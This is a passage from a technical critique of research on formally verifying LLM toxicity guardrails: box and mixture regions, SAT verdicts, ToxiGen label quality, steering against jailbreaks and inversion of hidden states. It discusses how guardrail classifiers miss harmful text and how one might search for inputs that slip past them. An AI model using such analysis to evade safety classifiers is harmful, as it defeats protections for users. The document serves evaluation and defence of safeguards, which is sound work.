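| GPT-2, several boxes | about 61% | about 65% | about 33 | about 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single box | 23% | 89% | about 3 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several boxes | at most 28% | about 64% | about 16 | about 36 |

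GPT-2's single box has good recall but contains a lot of harmless text on either reading. At its optimal threshold, GPT-2 blocks 25 of 100 benign records. If those are the same 100 records, as seems likely, then at least 19 harmless records, and probably about 40, are inside the "harmful" region even though the classifier correctly lets them through. The box is therefore SAT at that threshold. This is the desirable result, because certifying the box would require the classifier to block those harmless records.

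Llama-3.1-8B has the reverse problem. Its single box contains few benign records, but it also contains only 23% of the harmful ones. With only 100 records, the 95% interval for that figure runs from roughly 16% to 32%.

Kezins and colleagues then divided the harmful prompts into clusters with HDBSCAN and drew a separately rotated box around each. HDBSCAN finds groups of densely packed points. It measures the distance from each point to its m-th nearest neighbor, links the points into a tree, and keeps the groups that stay connected as the density requirement rises. The user sets a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters. Points in sparse areas are left out of every cluster, so no box is drawn to include them.

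For GPT-2, using several boxes instead of one raised precision but lowered recall. For BERT, precision stayed near 100% but recall fell. For Llama, recall rose by at most five records out of 100, which could easily be chance, and precision fell sharply. Kezins and colleagues chose the minimum cluster size (350 for GPT-2, 500 for BERT and 25 for Llama) by comparing results on these same test records, so the figures for several boxes may slightly overstate performance.

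The third shape has a curved boundary and comes from a Gaussian mixture, which describes the harmful points as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own center, weight and covariance matrix. A cloud can stretch in any direction if its covariance matrix is full, but only along the coordinate axes if the matrix is diagonal. The region contains every point where the mixture's density is above a cut-off, which Kezins and colleagues set at the 5th percentile. With diagonal covariance, region recall for Llama rose to as much as 97%.

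The cut-off largely explains the rise in recall from 23% to 97%. A 5th-percentile cut-off admits 95% of the construction points by design, so about 95% of new prompts from the same source should also fall inside, unless the mixture has fitted the construction set too closely. The box had no such target. Recall of 97% means that the diagonal mixture did not overfit much, but not that its boundary matches that of harmful text, since a region containing every possible text would score 100%. Judging the boundary also requires knowing how much benign text the mixture excludes, and Kezins and colleagues say only that diagonal mixtures are generally less precise than full ones.

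### Why Llama's single box misses so much

Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's low recall to how the larger model represents harm. In their view, it spreads harmful prompts across "a vast and highly dispersed manifold", while the smaller models keep them in a compact region. If that were right, large models would be harder to certify.

A calculation not in the paper suggests a more mundane explanation. Suppose a box has one axis, with limits at the lowest and highest of N construction values. The value of a new prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 values, and it falls outside the box only if it ranks first or last. The probability of this is 2/(N + 1), or about 0.02% with 9,900 construction prompts.

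But a prompt has to be within the limits on every axis, and one miss is enough to exclude it. The probability of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate axes. So for d axes,

region recall ≥ 1 − 2d/(N + 1)

The standard small versions of BERT and GPT-2 have representations with 768 entries, and Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096. Kezins and colleagues do not say which sizes of BERT and GPT-2 they used, but the small ones fit their modest hardware. The calculation then gives:

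| Number of axes | Lower bound on recall | Recall if misses on different axes were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 84% | 86% | 83% (GPT-2) |
| 4,096 | 17% | 44% | 23% (Llama-3.1-8B) |

This calculation does not depend on how either model represents harm. The rows differ only in their number of axes, and that difference is enough to produce a collapse of about the size observed.

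The calculation also shows why dispersion is an unlikely cause. If every harmful representation were ten times further from the center, the box would be ten times wider and the same new prompts would fall inside. The shape of the distribution along an axis makes no difference either, because the argument uses only ranks. The share of new prompts inside the box depends on the number of axes per construction prompt, and on whether a prompt that falls outside the box on one axis tends to fall outside on others. An axis along which the prompts hardly vary can exclude a new prompt as easily as the one along which they vary most.

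The bound is exact for axes chosen in advance, but Kezins and colleagues fit theirs to the construction prompts with SVD, which makes it approximate. The error tends to lower recall because SVD finds directions in which the construction prompts happen to vary very little, and new prompts usually vary more along them. For normally distributed points, the expected ratio of a new point's squared coordinate on an axis to the construction points' average squared coordinate on that axis is N/(N − d − 1), averaged over the axes. With N = 9,900 prompts, this is 1.08 for d = 768 axes and 1.71 for d = 4,096. Llama's box is therefore much too tight for new data, and recall well below 17% would not have been surprising.

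The same effect probably explains why BERT's full-covariance mixtures lost recall as the number of clouds increased. With more clouds, each one has fewer prompts to fit, so it fits them more tightly and leaves out more new prompts. For Llama, a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries to estimate from 9,900 prompts, and Kezins and colleagues could fit only one such cloud.

Llama's representations may well be dispersed, but low box recall is not evidence of it. Two simple experiments would test whether the number of axes is the cause instead. The first is to rebuild GPT-2's box from only about 1,860 prompts, which gives it the same ratio of axes to prompts as Llama's. If the number of axes is the cause, GPT-2's recall should fall to around Llama's level. The second is to build Llama's box from about 53,000 prompts, which gives it GPT-2's original ratio. Llama's recall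 should then rise to around GPT-2's original level if the same explanation holds.

The test records also provide direct evidence that Llama separates harmful text from benign text well. The flat boundary of its head puts all 100 harmful records and only three benign ones on the same side, regardless of how widely the harmful records are spread. The half-space on that side describes harm far better than the box does on these records, but it cannot serve as the specification because the classifier's own boundary defines it.

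### Clusters with fewer prompts than dimensions

Splitting the prompts into clusters makes the shortage of data worse, because n points can spread in at most n directions. If SVD fits the axes to a cluster of 25 prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the prompts vary along at most 25 axes. On each of the other 4,071, every prompt in the cluster has a coordinate of zero, so the box's lower and upper limits are both zero and it has no thickness.

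A new prompt would have to match those 4,071 zeros exactly to fall inside, which practically never happens. In a space of this size, any cluster with fewer than 4,096 prompts makes a box that is flat in some direction and has a region recall of zero. An UNSAT verdict on such a box would be correct but cover essentially no new text, much like verdicts on the smallest cubes in the earlier experiments.

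Yet Kezins and colleagues report recall of up to 28% for Llama's clustered boxes. One possible explanation is that a cluster contained several thousand prompts, which the minimum size of 25 allows. Another is that the software used a thin SVD and checked only a new prompt's reduced coordinates. In that case, recall would describe the unbounded region that the certificate does not cover. Harmless prompts could easily enter that region, which would fit the fall in precision from 89% to 64%. The paper does not give cluster sizes, so it does not show which explanation is correct.

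The paper's explanation is that Llama's harmful prompts are so scattered that even small clusters are "internally impure", meaning mixed with benign ones. That is hard to reconcile with a classifier that separates harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly using a single plane. The impurity more likely comes from loosely drawn boxes than from the representations themselves.

Adding a fixed margin on every axis would avoid flat boxes. The box would contain more unseen prompts, but its worst corner would move closer to the classifier's boundary, and the size of the margin would be another arbitrary choice in the specification. Discarding the axes with the least variation would also raise recall, but it would leave the region unbounded, as a thin SVD does.

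### Shapes learned from safe and unsafe text

The boxes and mixtures above use only harmful examples, with benign records used afterwards to measure how badly the shape fits. Casadio and colleagues took a step towards using both when they shrank their large box. For each ordinary query inside it, their algorithm moved one side just far enough to exclude that query, choosing the side whose move excluded the fewest sensitive queries. This removes the known ordinary queries but can leave their close paraphrases inside.

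One can also learn the shape from both safe and harmful text. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe a "safety polytope", a flat-sided region that represents safe text. Each side, or facet, is a linear constraint φ·f ≤ ξ, where f is a vector of features computed from the language model's internal activations. A text counts as safe if it satisfies every constraint and unsafe otherwise. The harmful region is therefore everything outside the polytope, which is generally not convex and extends without limit.

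The method treats the facets as a classifier and adjusts them by gradient descent, which keeps the problem manageable because it avoids computing a convex hull. Training penalizes a safe example if it comes too close to violating any facet. It assigns each unsafe example to one facet and penalizes the example if it doesn't clearly violate that facet. Before the facets are applied, a small learned layer (a weighted sum followed by a ReLU) converts the activations into features that are meant to separate different kinds of harm.

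The polytope was trained on the attack prompts that worked best against each language model and tested on held-out ones. The table compares the polytope's accuracy with that of an ordinary neural network of the same size.

| Language model | Polytope accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% |

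The ordinary network was a more accurate detector than the flat-sided shape in all three cases. Chen and colleagues value the shape mainly because they can use it to steer the model. When an activation violates one of the shape's constraints during generation, they move it to a nearby point that satisfies them all. This reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama-2, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2. Steering with the ordinary network protected the models less well. Under many attacks, however, the steered Ministral model produced incoherent text.

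They also varied the number of facets and tested on BeaverTails, a dataset of 330,000 labeled sentences in 14 categories of harm. For Ministral, average accuracy was 76.8% with one facet and 82.5% with 40. One facet makes a single cut, as a linear head does, but in the space of learned features. The other 39 together added less than six percentage points. Many facets were rarely active in training, but some specialized. One responded most to sexual content and another to bullying, although the only training labels were "safe" and "unsafe".

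These results give a detector's average performance on test examples, but they do not prove anything that holds for every point in a region. Chen and colleagues say that their method lacks a rigorous theory and that existing mathematical results on learning polytopes rely on strong assumptions that are hard to verify in practice.

Combining the two approaches by using the outside of the polytope as the harmful region for a formal proof almost always fails when the head is linear. Suppose for simplicity that the facets apply directly to the classifier's representations. The unsafe side of each facet is a half-space, and so is the region the head flags. One half-space contains another only if their boundaries are parallel. If the boundaries are even slightly tilted relative to each other, moving far enough along the facet in the right direction brings the logit below any threshold. A polytope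 with two non-parallel facets therefore always gives a SAT verdict, whatever the classifier's weights.

The escape points may be very far from any real text, so a natural fix is to bound the region. One could start with a box around the known harmful prompts and cut away the part inside the safety polytope. This leaves a union of pieces, one for each facet, and a linear program can find the lowest logit in each. Unlike a plain box, this region leaves out some empty corners, chosen using benign examples. Neither Kezins and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues try this, and the polytope's learned feature layer would require a more general verifier than a linear program.

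Even if using a polytope worked, it would change what the certificate means. A polytope trained on safe and unsafe text is itself a classifier, and it misclassifies about 9% of the test prompts for Llama-2. An UNSAT verdict would prove that the guardrail flags everything inside the box that the polytope classifies as unsafe. If the polytope misclassified a harmful prompt as safe, the region would exclude that prompt, and the guardrail could miss it and still be certified.

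## What the SAT verdicts on three toxicity classifiers show

Kezins and colleagues ran the corner check on their three classifiers with boxes built from all 10,000 harmful ToxiGen records. They checked both one large box and a set of smaller boxes at each classifier's optimal and pessimistic thresholds, and every check returned SAT.

| Classifier | Minimum cluster size | Optimal threshold | Pessimistic threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 records | One box | Several boxes |
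|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 | SAT | SAT |
| GPT-2 | 350 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 | SAT | SAT |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 | SAT | SAT |

The lowest scores come from a separate step, in which the researchers ran the classifiers on the construction prompts themselves to find out what had caused the SAT verdicts. Several of the prompts scored far below the thresholds.

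Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" and that the verdicts prove this mathematically. They also argue that the low-scoring prompts show the verdicts are not just artifacts of loosely drawn boxes. The low scores are evidence of a problem if the records are correctly labeled. The verdicts add very little to that evidence, because most of them would probably have been SAT however good the classifiers were.

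### Why the single boxes had to fail

The single box contains the representation of every construction record, including the one that BERT scores at 0.070. That score is below both of BERT's thresholds, so the box has to be SAT. The same reasoning applies to GPT-2 and Llama, and the corner formula isn't needed to establish any of the three verdicts.

Listing the scores takes almost no extra computation, since drawing the box already requires every record's representation. The list is more useful than the verdict because it shows which prompts got through and how far each fell short. It also gives the number of misses, which Kezins and colleagues do not report.

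The boxes would probably have failed even without any misses. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. Suppose that the records' coordinates along the box's axes are uncorrelated and roughly bell-shaped, and let s be the standard deviation of their logits. The most extreme of 10,000 bell-shaped values is typically about 3.85 standard deviations from the mean, so the lowest-scoring record should have a logit about 3.85s below average. The worst corner combines the most unfavorable value on every axis. If all d axes contribute equally to the variation in the logit, then

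average logit − logit at the worst corner ≈ 3.85 × √d × s

This is about 107s for 768 axes and 246s for Llama's 4,096. Equal contributions are the least favorable case, but even if a single axis accounted for 99% of the variance and the rest shared the remaining 1% equally, the corner would still be about 14s below average with 768 axes and 28s with 4,096.

So a classifier whose average logit on harmful records was 6s above the threshold would probably flag all 10,000 of them and still fail the check. This would explain why GPT-2 and Llama received the same verdict, although Llama separates harmful from benign text far better. The low-scoring prompts show that the classifiers make mistakes, but not that the boxes were tight enough for the verdict to depend on those mistakes.

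One could test this by removing every record that scores below the threshold, redrawing the box and repeating the check. If the verdict is still SAT, empty space in the box is enough to cause it.

### A threshold set on 100 records

The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful evaluation records. Kezins and colleagues describe it as a zero-miss guarantee on the observed data, but it guarantees no misses only on those 100 records, and they built the boxes from 10,000.

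If the 100 were a random sample of the 10,000, there would be only a 1% chance that they included the lowest-scoring record. Otherwise, at least one record outside the sample would score below the threshold. On average, about 98 of the remaining 9,900 records (1 in 101) would score below it, though the number could easily be 20 or 200 for any one classifier. A threshold with no misses on the full set would have to be below 0.070 for BERT, 0.003 for Llama and 0.002 for GPT-2. GPT-2 blocks 83 of 100 benign records at 0.15, so it would block at least that many at 0.002.

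The record counts suggest that the 100 evaluation records are among the 10,000. If they are, the record that sets the pessimistic threshold is inside the single box, and its score exactly equals the threshold. Certification requires every point in the box to score strictly above the threshold, so no classifier could have passed this check, except through rounding in the reported thresholds.

Llama's results show the effect of sample size most clearly. It flagged all 100 harmful evaluation records, scoring each at 0.80 or more, but gave one of the 10,000 in the larger test a score of 0.003. Kezins and colleagues take their results as a demonstration that "empirical robustness and formal safety are not equivalent". That is true in general, but this comparison is between two empirical tests, one on 100 records that found no misses and one on 10,000 that found some.

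### What could have caused the failures with several boxes

The verdicts for several boxes are harder to interpret, because HDBSCAN leaves points in sparse areas out of every cluster. A harmful prompt that the classifier scores at 0.003 may well be unusual enough to be left out. In that case the boxes might contain no misclassified prompts, and the SAT verdict would come only from a corner of a box where there are no prompts. The misclassified prompts might instead resemble one another and form their own cluster.

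Kezins and colleagues do not say which of these happened. They report one verdict for each set of boxes, and that verdict is SAT if even one box fails. The minimum cluster sizes allow up to 20 boxes for BERT, 28 for GPT-2 and 400 for Llama. If Llama had 400 boxes, the verdict would be the same whether one failed or all of them did.

Two scores per box would be enough to find the cause: the score at the worst corner, which the verifier has already computed, and the lowest score of any construction prompt inside the box. If the corner scores at or below the threshold but every prompt in the box scores above it, the failure comes from a part of the box that contains no construction prompts. If a prompt in the box also scores at or below the threshold, the classifier has missed a known example. The search for prompts inside each box should cover all 10,000, since a prompt that HDBSCAN discarded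 as an outlier can still fall inside a box drawn around other prompts.

Some of the small boxes may well have passed, because a box that is flat in most directions has a much less extreme worst corner. But passing would mean little, since such boxes contain almost no new text.

### Whether the missed records are harmful

A low score is a mistake only if the record is actually harmful. To produce the 274,186 statements in *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 example sentences about one of 13 minority groups and had it write another. If the examples were hateful, they labeled the new statement toxic, regardless of its content.

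GPT-3 did not always follow the examples. Hartvigsen and colleagues asked people to rate the statements it generated from a sample of 62 toxic prompts. The raters' judgment matched the toxic label for 67.7% of the statements produced with ordinary sampling and 40.3% of those produced with ALICE, a method that steers GPT-3 towards statements that a toxicity classifier gets wrong. ALICE produced only about 5% of the dataset, but if the 67.7% figure holds for the rest, roughly a third of the statements labeled toxic would not seem toxic to a reader. Some cases are also debatable. In a larger sample of 792 statements, all three raters agreed on only 55%, though at least two agreed on 93%.

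How much this matters depends on what the classifiers read. Kezins and colleagues call their records "exchanges" and print two that got past the classifiers. The user's prompt is a list of prejudiced statements about women in the first and about Chinese people in the second, and GPT-3 wrote the continuation in both. The first response is an irrelevant remark about articles from the Philadelphia area. The second repeats a stereotype about pronunciation and then goes off topic.

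If the classifier should judge the whole exchange, both examples are clear misses, because the user's text is plainly hateful. Most other records with a toxic label would also be harmful, because they would contain a similar list. If the classifier should judge only the response, it was right to pass the first example, and a large share of the 10,000 labels may be wrong. The word "exchanges" suggests that the classifiers read both parts, but the paper doesn't state this.

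Mislabeled records are also most likely to be among the lowest-scoring of the 10,000 supposedly harmful records, because a good classifier gives its lowest scores to harmless text. This applies especially to Llama, which separated the evaluation records almost perfectly. Someone has to read the lowest-scoring records before treating them as failures.

A SAT verdict is very sensitive to such labeling errors. If ten of the 10,000 records were harmless but labeled harmful, and the classifier made no mistakes, the single box would still contain ten escaping points, while measured recall would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

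### Whether a failing point can be turned back into text

A failure caused by an empty corner, unlike one caused by a known prompt, comes with only a vector and no text. Kezins and colleagues write that it is "fundamentally impossible" to turn such a vector back into a sequence of tokens, because it is a highly compressed encoding of everything before it.

Compression is a doubtful explanation, at least for GPT-2. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a text of 512 tokens, the longest used in training, takes about 8,000 bits to specify. A vector with 768 entries of 32 bits each has 24,576 bits, enough that every possible text could have its own vector.

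Different texts almost certainly get different vectors in decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves this for the final-token vector, which the classification head reads. The proof treats the squared distance between two different texts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because the model consists of very smooth operations, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Constructing weights that separate the two texts rules out the first case. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same vector, and training doesn't change this because gradient descent cannot move a set of weights with positive volume into one with no volume. The number of texts up to a given length is finite, so the result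 holds for all pairs of them at once.

The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in actual models. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts, drawn from a set of 100,000, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest final-layer vectors were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) also found no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but it found a few at 4 bits.

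Knowing that a vector belongs to only one text doesn't provide a practical way to find that text. SIPIT, the recovery algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues describe, needs the vectors at every position in a layer. The first position's vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that vector. It then uses the known first token to find the second in the same way, and so on. It exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2, taking 28 seconds on average. Recovery from the final vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

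A more recent study, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), also required the vectors at every position, in this case from the last layer of GPT-2's smallest version. For each position, the method adjusted an artificial input vector until the model's output matched the target, then looked for a real token nearby. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token texts exactly, and 97.5% with more optimization steps and more candidate tokens. Most errors involved very common words and punctuation, whose input vectors are crowded together. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered every text and was much faster.

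Neither method works on a failing corner, because a corner is a single vector without vectors for the earlier positions. The results also don't cover BERT, which is an encoder-only model. Słowikowski and Majewski note that the proof excludes such models and that the question is still open for them. Working from left to right wouldn't help with BERT, since the vector at its first position already depends on the whole text.

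These results are about vectors that came from a text. Von Strauss states explicitly that a vector has a unique source text if it is in the image of the model, meaning the set of vectors that texts can produce. An arbitrary corner of a box is probably not in that set.

The same count of bits makes this plausible. GPT-2 has about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of up to 512 tokens but about 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible vectors, so fewer than one vector in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ can correspond to a text. The corner also has an extreme value on every axis at once, and the records used to build the box are nowhere near that extreme.

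For many models, a more exact argument comes from layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries, rescales the vector to a fixed length, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, point out that the outputs of this step cannot fill the whole space. They lie on a curved surface, like the skin of a stretched ball. BERT normalizes at the end of every block. GPT-2 normalizes once more after its last block, and Llama does something similar that fixes only the length. If the classification head reads the normalized vector, as it does in standard versions of GPT-2 and Llama, then no input can reach a corner that isn't on the surface, and a corner would be on the surface only by coincidence.

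Jiang and Haghtalab also prove a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In models that normalize at the start of each block, as GPT-2 and Llama do, the last block can output any vector before the final normalization. Each block adds a correction to its input, and the correction depends only on the normalized input, so its size is bounded. To output a target y, the input x must equal y minus the correction at x. The map from x to y minus the correction at x is continuous and sends a large enough ball into itself, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that such an x exists.

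But the proof lets the attacker choose the input vectors freely. Someone typing into a chat window can only choose tokens, each of which has a fixed input vector, and Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly apply to token-based attacks. The final normalization would limit even an attacker with full control of the input vectors to the curved surface.

The corner is the lowest-scoring point in the box, but other points below the threshold may belong to real texts. A developer could therefore search for any text whose representation falls inside the box and scores at or below the threshold. Checking a candidate takes one run of the classifier and a comparison with the box's limits.

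Finding a candidate may be much harder. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) faced a comparable problem in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, where they tried to recover a hidden instruction, such as one to love cats, from number sequences that a model generated while following it. They show that such data identify the instruction in theory, partly by extending the proof that different texts get different vectors. In practice, seven of the eight existing search methods they tried never produced a prompt naming the right animal in 20 attempts each. Their own method did so 18 times, but recovered approximations of the instruction rather than its exact words.

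A successful search could also find harmless text, such as the benign records in GPT-2's single box that the classifier correctly passes. Each of these records is a failing point that corresponds to real, readable text, but none shows the classifier missing harmful text.

### What a SAT verdict supports

A SAT verdict for a box shows only that some combination of coordinates, each within the range found among known harmful prompts, scores at or below the threshold. If the box has hundreds or thousands of axes, such a combination probably exists for almost any useful classifier. The verdict doesn't show that any text produces that combination, or that such a text would be harmful.

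If the box also contains a misclassified prompt, and a reader confirms that the prompt is harmful, the classifier has a failure that a user could reproduce by typing the prompt. The prompt and its score establish this failure without the box. Kezins and colleagues argue from their results that red-teaming cannot substitute for verification, but the only failures they can show as actual text came from running the classifiers on labeled examples, which is ordinary testing.

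## Certificates from a fitted distribution of harm

A box fails if one corner crosses the classifier's boundary, even if no text lies near that corner. Kezins and colleagues also propose a certificate expressed as a percentage. They fit a probability distribution to the harmful representations and calculate the share of it that lies above the threshold, which is the certified coverage.

This probability is the result itself, unlike the small chance of a wrong verdict in the probabilistic verifiers that Casadio and colleagues describe.

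### From clouds of vectors to one percentage

The distribution is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds, which Kezins and colleagues also used to draw curved regions. The usual way to fit one is the expectation–maximization algorithm. It starts with K rough clouds and gives every prompt a membership weight for each cloud, based on how likely that cloud is to have produced the prompt's representation. It then recalculates each cloud's center and spread as weighted averages over the prompts, updates the weights, and repeats until the fit stops improving. With more than one cloud, the result can depend on where the algorithm starts. scikit-learn's *GaussianMixture*, a widely used implementation, tries only one starting point by default and does not fix the random seed, so two runs on the same prompts may give different certificates.

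A weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates is itself Gaussian. The head therefore turns each cloud of vectors into an ordinary bell curve of logits, and tables of the bell curve give the share above any threshold. Adding up these shares over the clouds gives

coverage = π₁[1 − Φ((t − m₁)/s₁)] + … + π_K[1 − Φ((t − m_K)/s_K)]

where, for cloud c:

- π_c is the cloud's weight, its share of the whole distribution. The weights add up to 1.
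- m_c = w·μ_c + b is the cloud's average logit, where μ_c is its center and w and b are the head's weights and bias.
- s_c = √(wᵀΣ_c w) is the standard deviation of its logits, where Σ_c is its covariance matrix.
- t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is the threshold τ as a logit.
- Φ(u) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below u.

The formula takes in the entire distribution. The 5th-percentile cut-off that defines the curved regions plays no part in it.

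The made-up head has weights (1, −2), a bias of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, and the three harmful prompts are at (1, −1), (3, 2) and (2, 0). A single Gaussian fitted to the prompts has its center at (2, 0.33). Its mean logit is 3.33, with a standard deviation of 1.70. The threshold corresponds to a logit of 0, so the coverage is Φ(3.33/1.70), or about 0.975. The classifier flags all three prompts, but 2.5% of the fitted distribution falls below the threshold and counts as uncovered.

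Kezins and colleagues used a different mixture for each classifier. The table sets their results beside classifier recall on the 100 harmful evaluation records.

| Classifier | Clouds | Covariance | Coverage, optimal threshold | Recall, optimal threshold | Coverage, pessimistic threshold | Recall, pessimistic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | full | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
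| GPT-2 | 3 | full | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | diagonal | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The paper concludes that coverage stays robust for GPT-2 and Llama as the threshold varies, but is volatile for BERT. There is no evidence of this robustness for Llama, because its two thresholds are the same number and the table repeats a single measurement.

### Why the certificate is a smoothed recall

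With one cloud and a full covariance matrix, the certificate doesn't depend on the geometry of the representations. The following two-step derivation is not in the paper.

Fitting a single Gaussian means setting μ to the average of the N construction representations and Σ to their covariance matrix. The head is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the logit of the average representation is the average of the logits:

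w·μ + b = average of (w·xᵢ + b) = m

The variance works the same way. Multiplying the covariance matrix by w on both sides gives the average of (w·(xᵢ − μ))², and w·(xᵢ − μ) is just the distance of prompt i's logit from the average logit. So wᵀΣw is the variance of the logits, s², and

coverage = Φ((m − t)/s)

Anyone who has run the classifier on the construction set can therefore calculate the certificate from two summary statistics of its output, without fitting a distribution in 768 or 4,096 dimensions. The certificate estimates the classifier's recall on the construction prompts, which is the share of them with logits above t. In practice, it differs from a direct count only because it replaces the actual logits with a bell curve.

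Much the same holds for several clouds with full covariance matrices, as with GPT-2. Each m_c is then an average of the prompts' logits, weighted by membership, and each s_c² is their variance under the same weights. The vectors affect these values only by determining the memberships.

A single-cloud certificate also avoids the shortage of data that led Kezins and colleagues to use diagonal matrices for Llama. It needs only the spread of the logits, and 10,000 prompts are plenty to estimate that for a model of any size.

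Medical statisticians have long used the same estimate. To judge a blood test, they may fit one bell curve to healthy patients' results and another to sick patients' results, then take the share of the second curve above a cutoff as the test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall. They call this the binormal model. Ghosal (2025), in *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*, compared it with other methods on simulated data. When the scores were normal but the two groups had different spreads, the binormal model estimated the cutoff that maximizes Youden's J with almost no bias, unlike the plain empirical method. With strongly skewed scores and 100 patients per group, the binormal model typically understated a high AUC by 0.16, while the empirical estimate was about right. The review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*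 describes the binormal model as theoretical and not observed in real life, and favors estimates without the assumption when the data do not fit it.

Smoothing is most useful when data are scarce. With 10,000 prompts treated as a random sample, the fraction the classifier flags has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, so fitting a bell curve can remove little sampling error.

### BERT's coverage worked backwards

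Because BERT's certificate uses a single full-covariance cloud, the two published coverages are enough to estimate where its logits lie. The thresholds 0.48 and 0.13 correspond to logits of −0.08 and −1.90.

A coverage of 0.55 means that the average logit, m, is 0.126 standard deviations above the first threshold, so m + 0.08 = 0.126s, where s is the standard deviation. A coverage that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, which means that the average is at least 2.576 standard deviations above the second threshold, so m + 1.90 ≥ 2.576s. Subtracting the equation from the inequality gives 1.82 ≥ 2.45s. The standard deviation is therefore at most about 0.75, and the average logit is between −0.08 and about 0.01.

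A logit of 0 is a score of 0.50, so BERT's average harmful prompt scores close to its 0.48 threshold. Even with the largest possible standard deviation, about two-thirds of the fitted distribution scores between 0.32 and 0.68, so small changes in the threshold move many prompts across it. On the same curve, coverage would be about 0.30 at a threshold of 0.60, 0.71 at 0.40 and 0.88 at 0.30.

The range between BERT's two thresholds contains 45% of the fitted distribution. Kezins and colleagues nevertheless call the drop to 0.55 a "coverage collapse" and attribute it to "a sparsely populated safety margin". The threshold at 0.48 falls in the middle of the harmful prompts, and coverage rises smoothly as the threshold moves down. BERT's two thresholds are also unusually far apart relative to the spread of its logits, at nearly two and a half standard deviations or more. If a single bell curve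 describes GPT-2 tolerably well, its two thresholds are only about 0.8 standard deviations apart and its average harmful prompt scores around 0.8. Lowering the threshold can't change GPT-2's coverage much, because most of the distribution is already above it.

Coverage at BERT's lower threshold rounds to 1.00 but is incomplete. A bell curve has no lower end, so the formula never gives exactly 1, and a figure that rounds to 1.00 is consistent with as many as 50 misses in 10,000. BERT does miss at least one prompt, the construction prompt that it scores at 0.070.

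### The gap between coverage and measured recall

If certified coverage is a smoothed recall, it should be close to the recall measured on the evaluation records, and for GPT-2 it is. With 85 of 100 records flagged, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 0.77 to 0.91, which includes the certified 0.90. At the pessimistic threshold, where measured recall is 1.00 by construction, the certified coverage of 0.98 is close to the 0.99 expected for a threshold set by the lowest of 100 scores.

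For the other two classifiers, the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. If BERT's recall were 0.55, it would flag 86 or more of 100 randomly sampled harmful prompts less than once in a billion tries. If a fifth of Llama's harmful prompts scored below 0.80, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about once in five billion tries.

One possible cause is that the 100 evaluation records are not typical of the 10,000. They might come from only a few of ToxiGen's 13 groups, or from the part of the file that is easiest to classify. In that case, the certificate could be accurate for the construction set, and the recall figures would be too high.

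The bell curve might also fit badly. Suppose 86% of BERT's harmful prompts had a logit of 0.31 and the other 14% had −1.82. The average would be 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.74, so the certificate would give 0.55 and 1.00, exactly as published, although the classifier flags 86% of the prompts at its optimal threshold. Real logits would not fall at just two values, but a separate low-scoring group of roughly this size would have a similar effect. The thresholds provide slight evidence of something like this. BERT's pessimistic threshold, the lowest score among the 100 records, is about what the fitted curve predicts for the lowest of 100. So the 100 records resemble the curve at the bottom of the range but differ from it in the middle.

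The certificate needs only the logit to be normally distributed, and evidence about the shape of language-model vectors doesn't establish that. *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* (2021) examined 224,970 BERT vectors from 4,000 sentences and judged that each coordinate is probably close to normal, based on plots instead of formal tests, which reject even trivial departures in a sample that large. Testing all the coordinates together is harder. *QAEncoder* (2024) reports that when the sample was too small, a standard multivariate test often rejected 768-dimensional data that really were normal. Even if each coordinate looks normal, the logit may not be. Training has pushed harmful and harmless text apart along the direction that the classifier head uses, so prompts that confuse the classifier may well form a separate group there. A plot of 10,000 logits against a bell curve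 would show whether the logit is normal.

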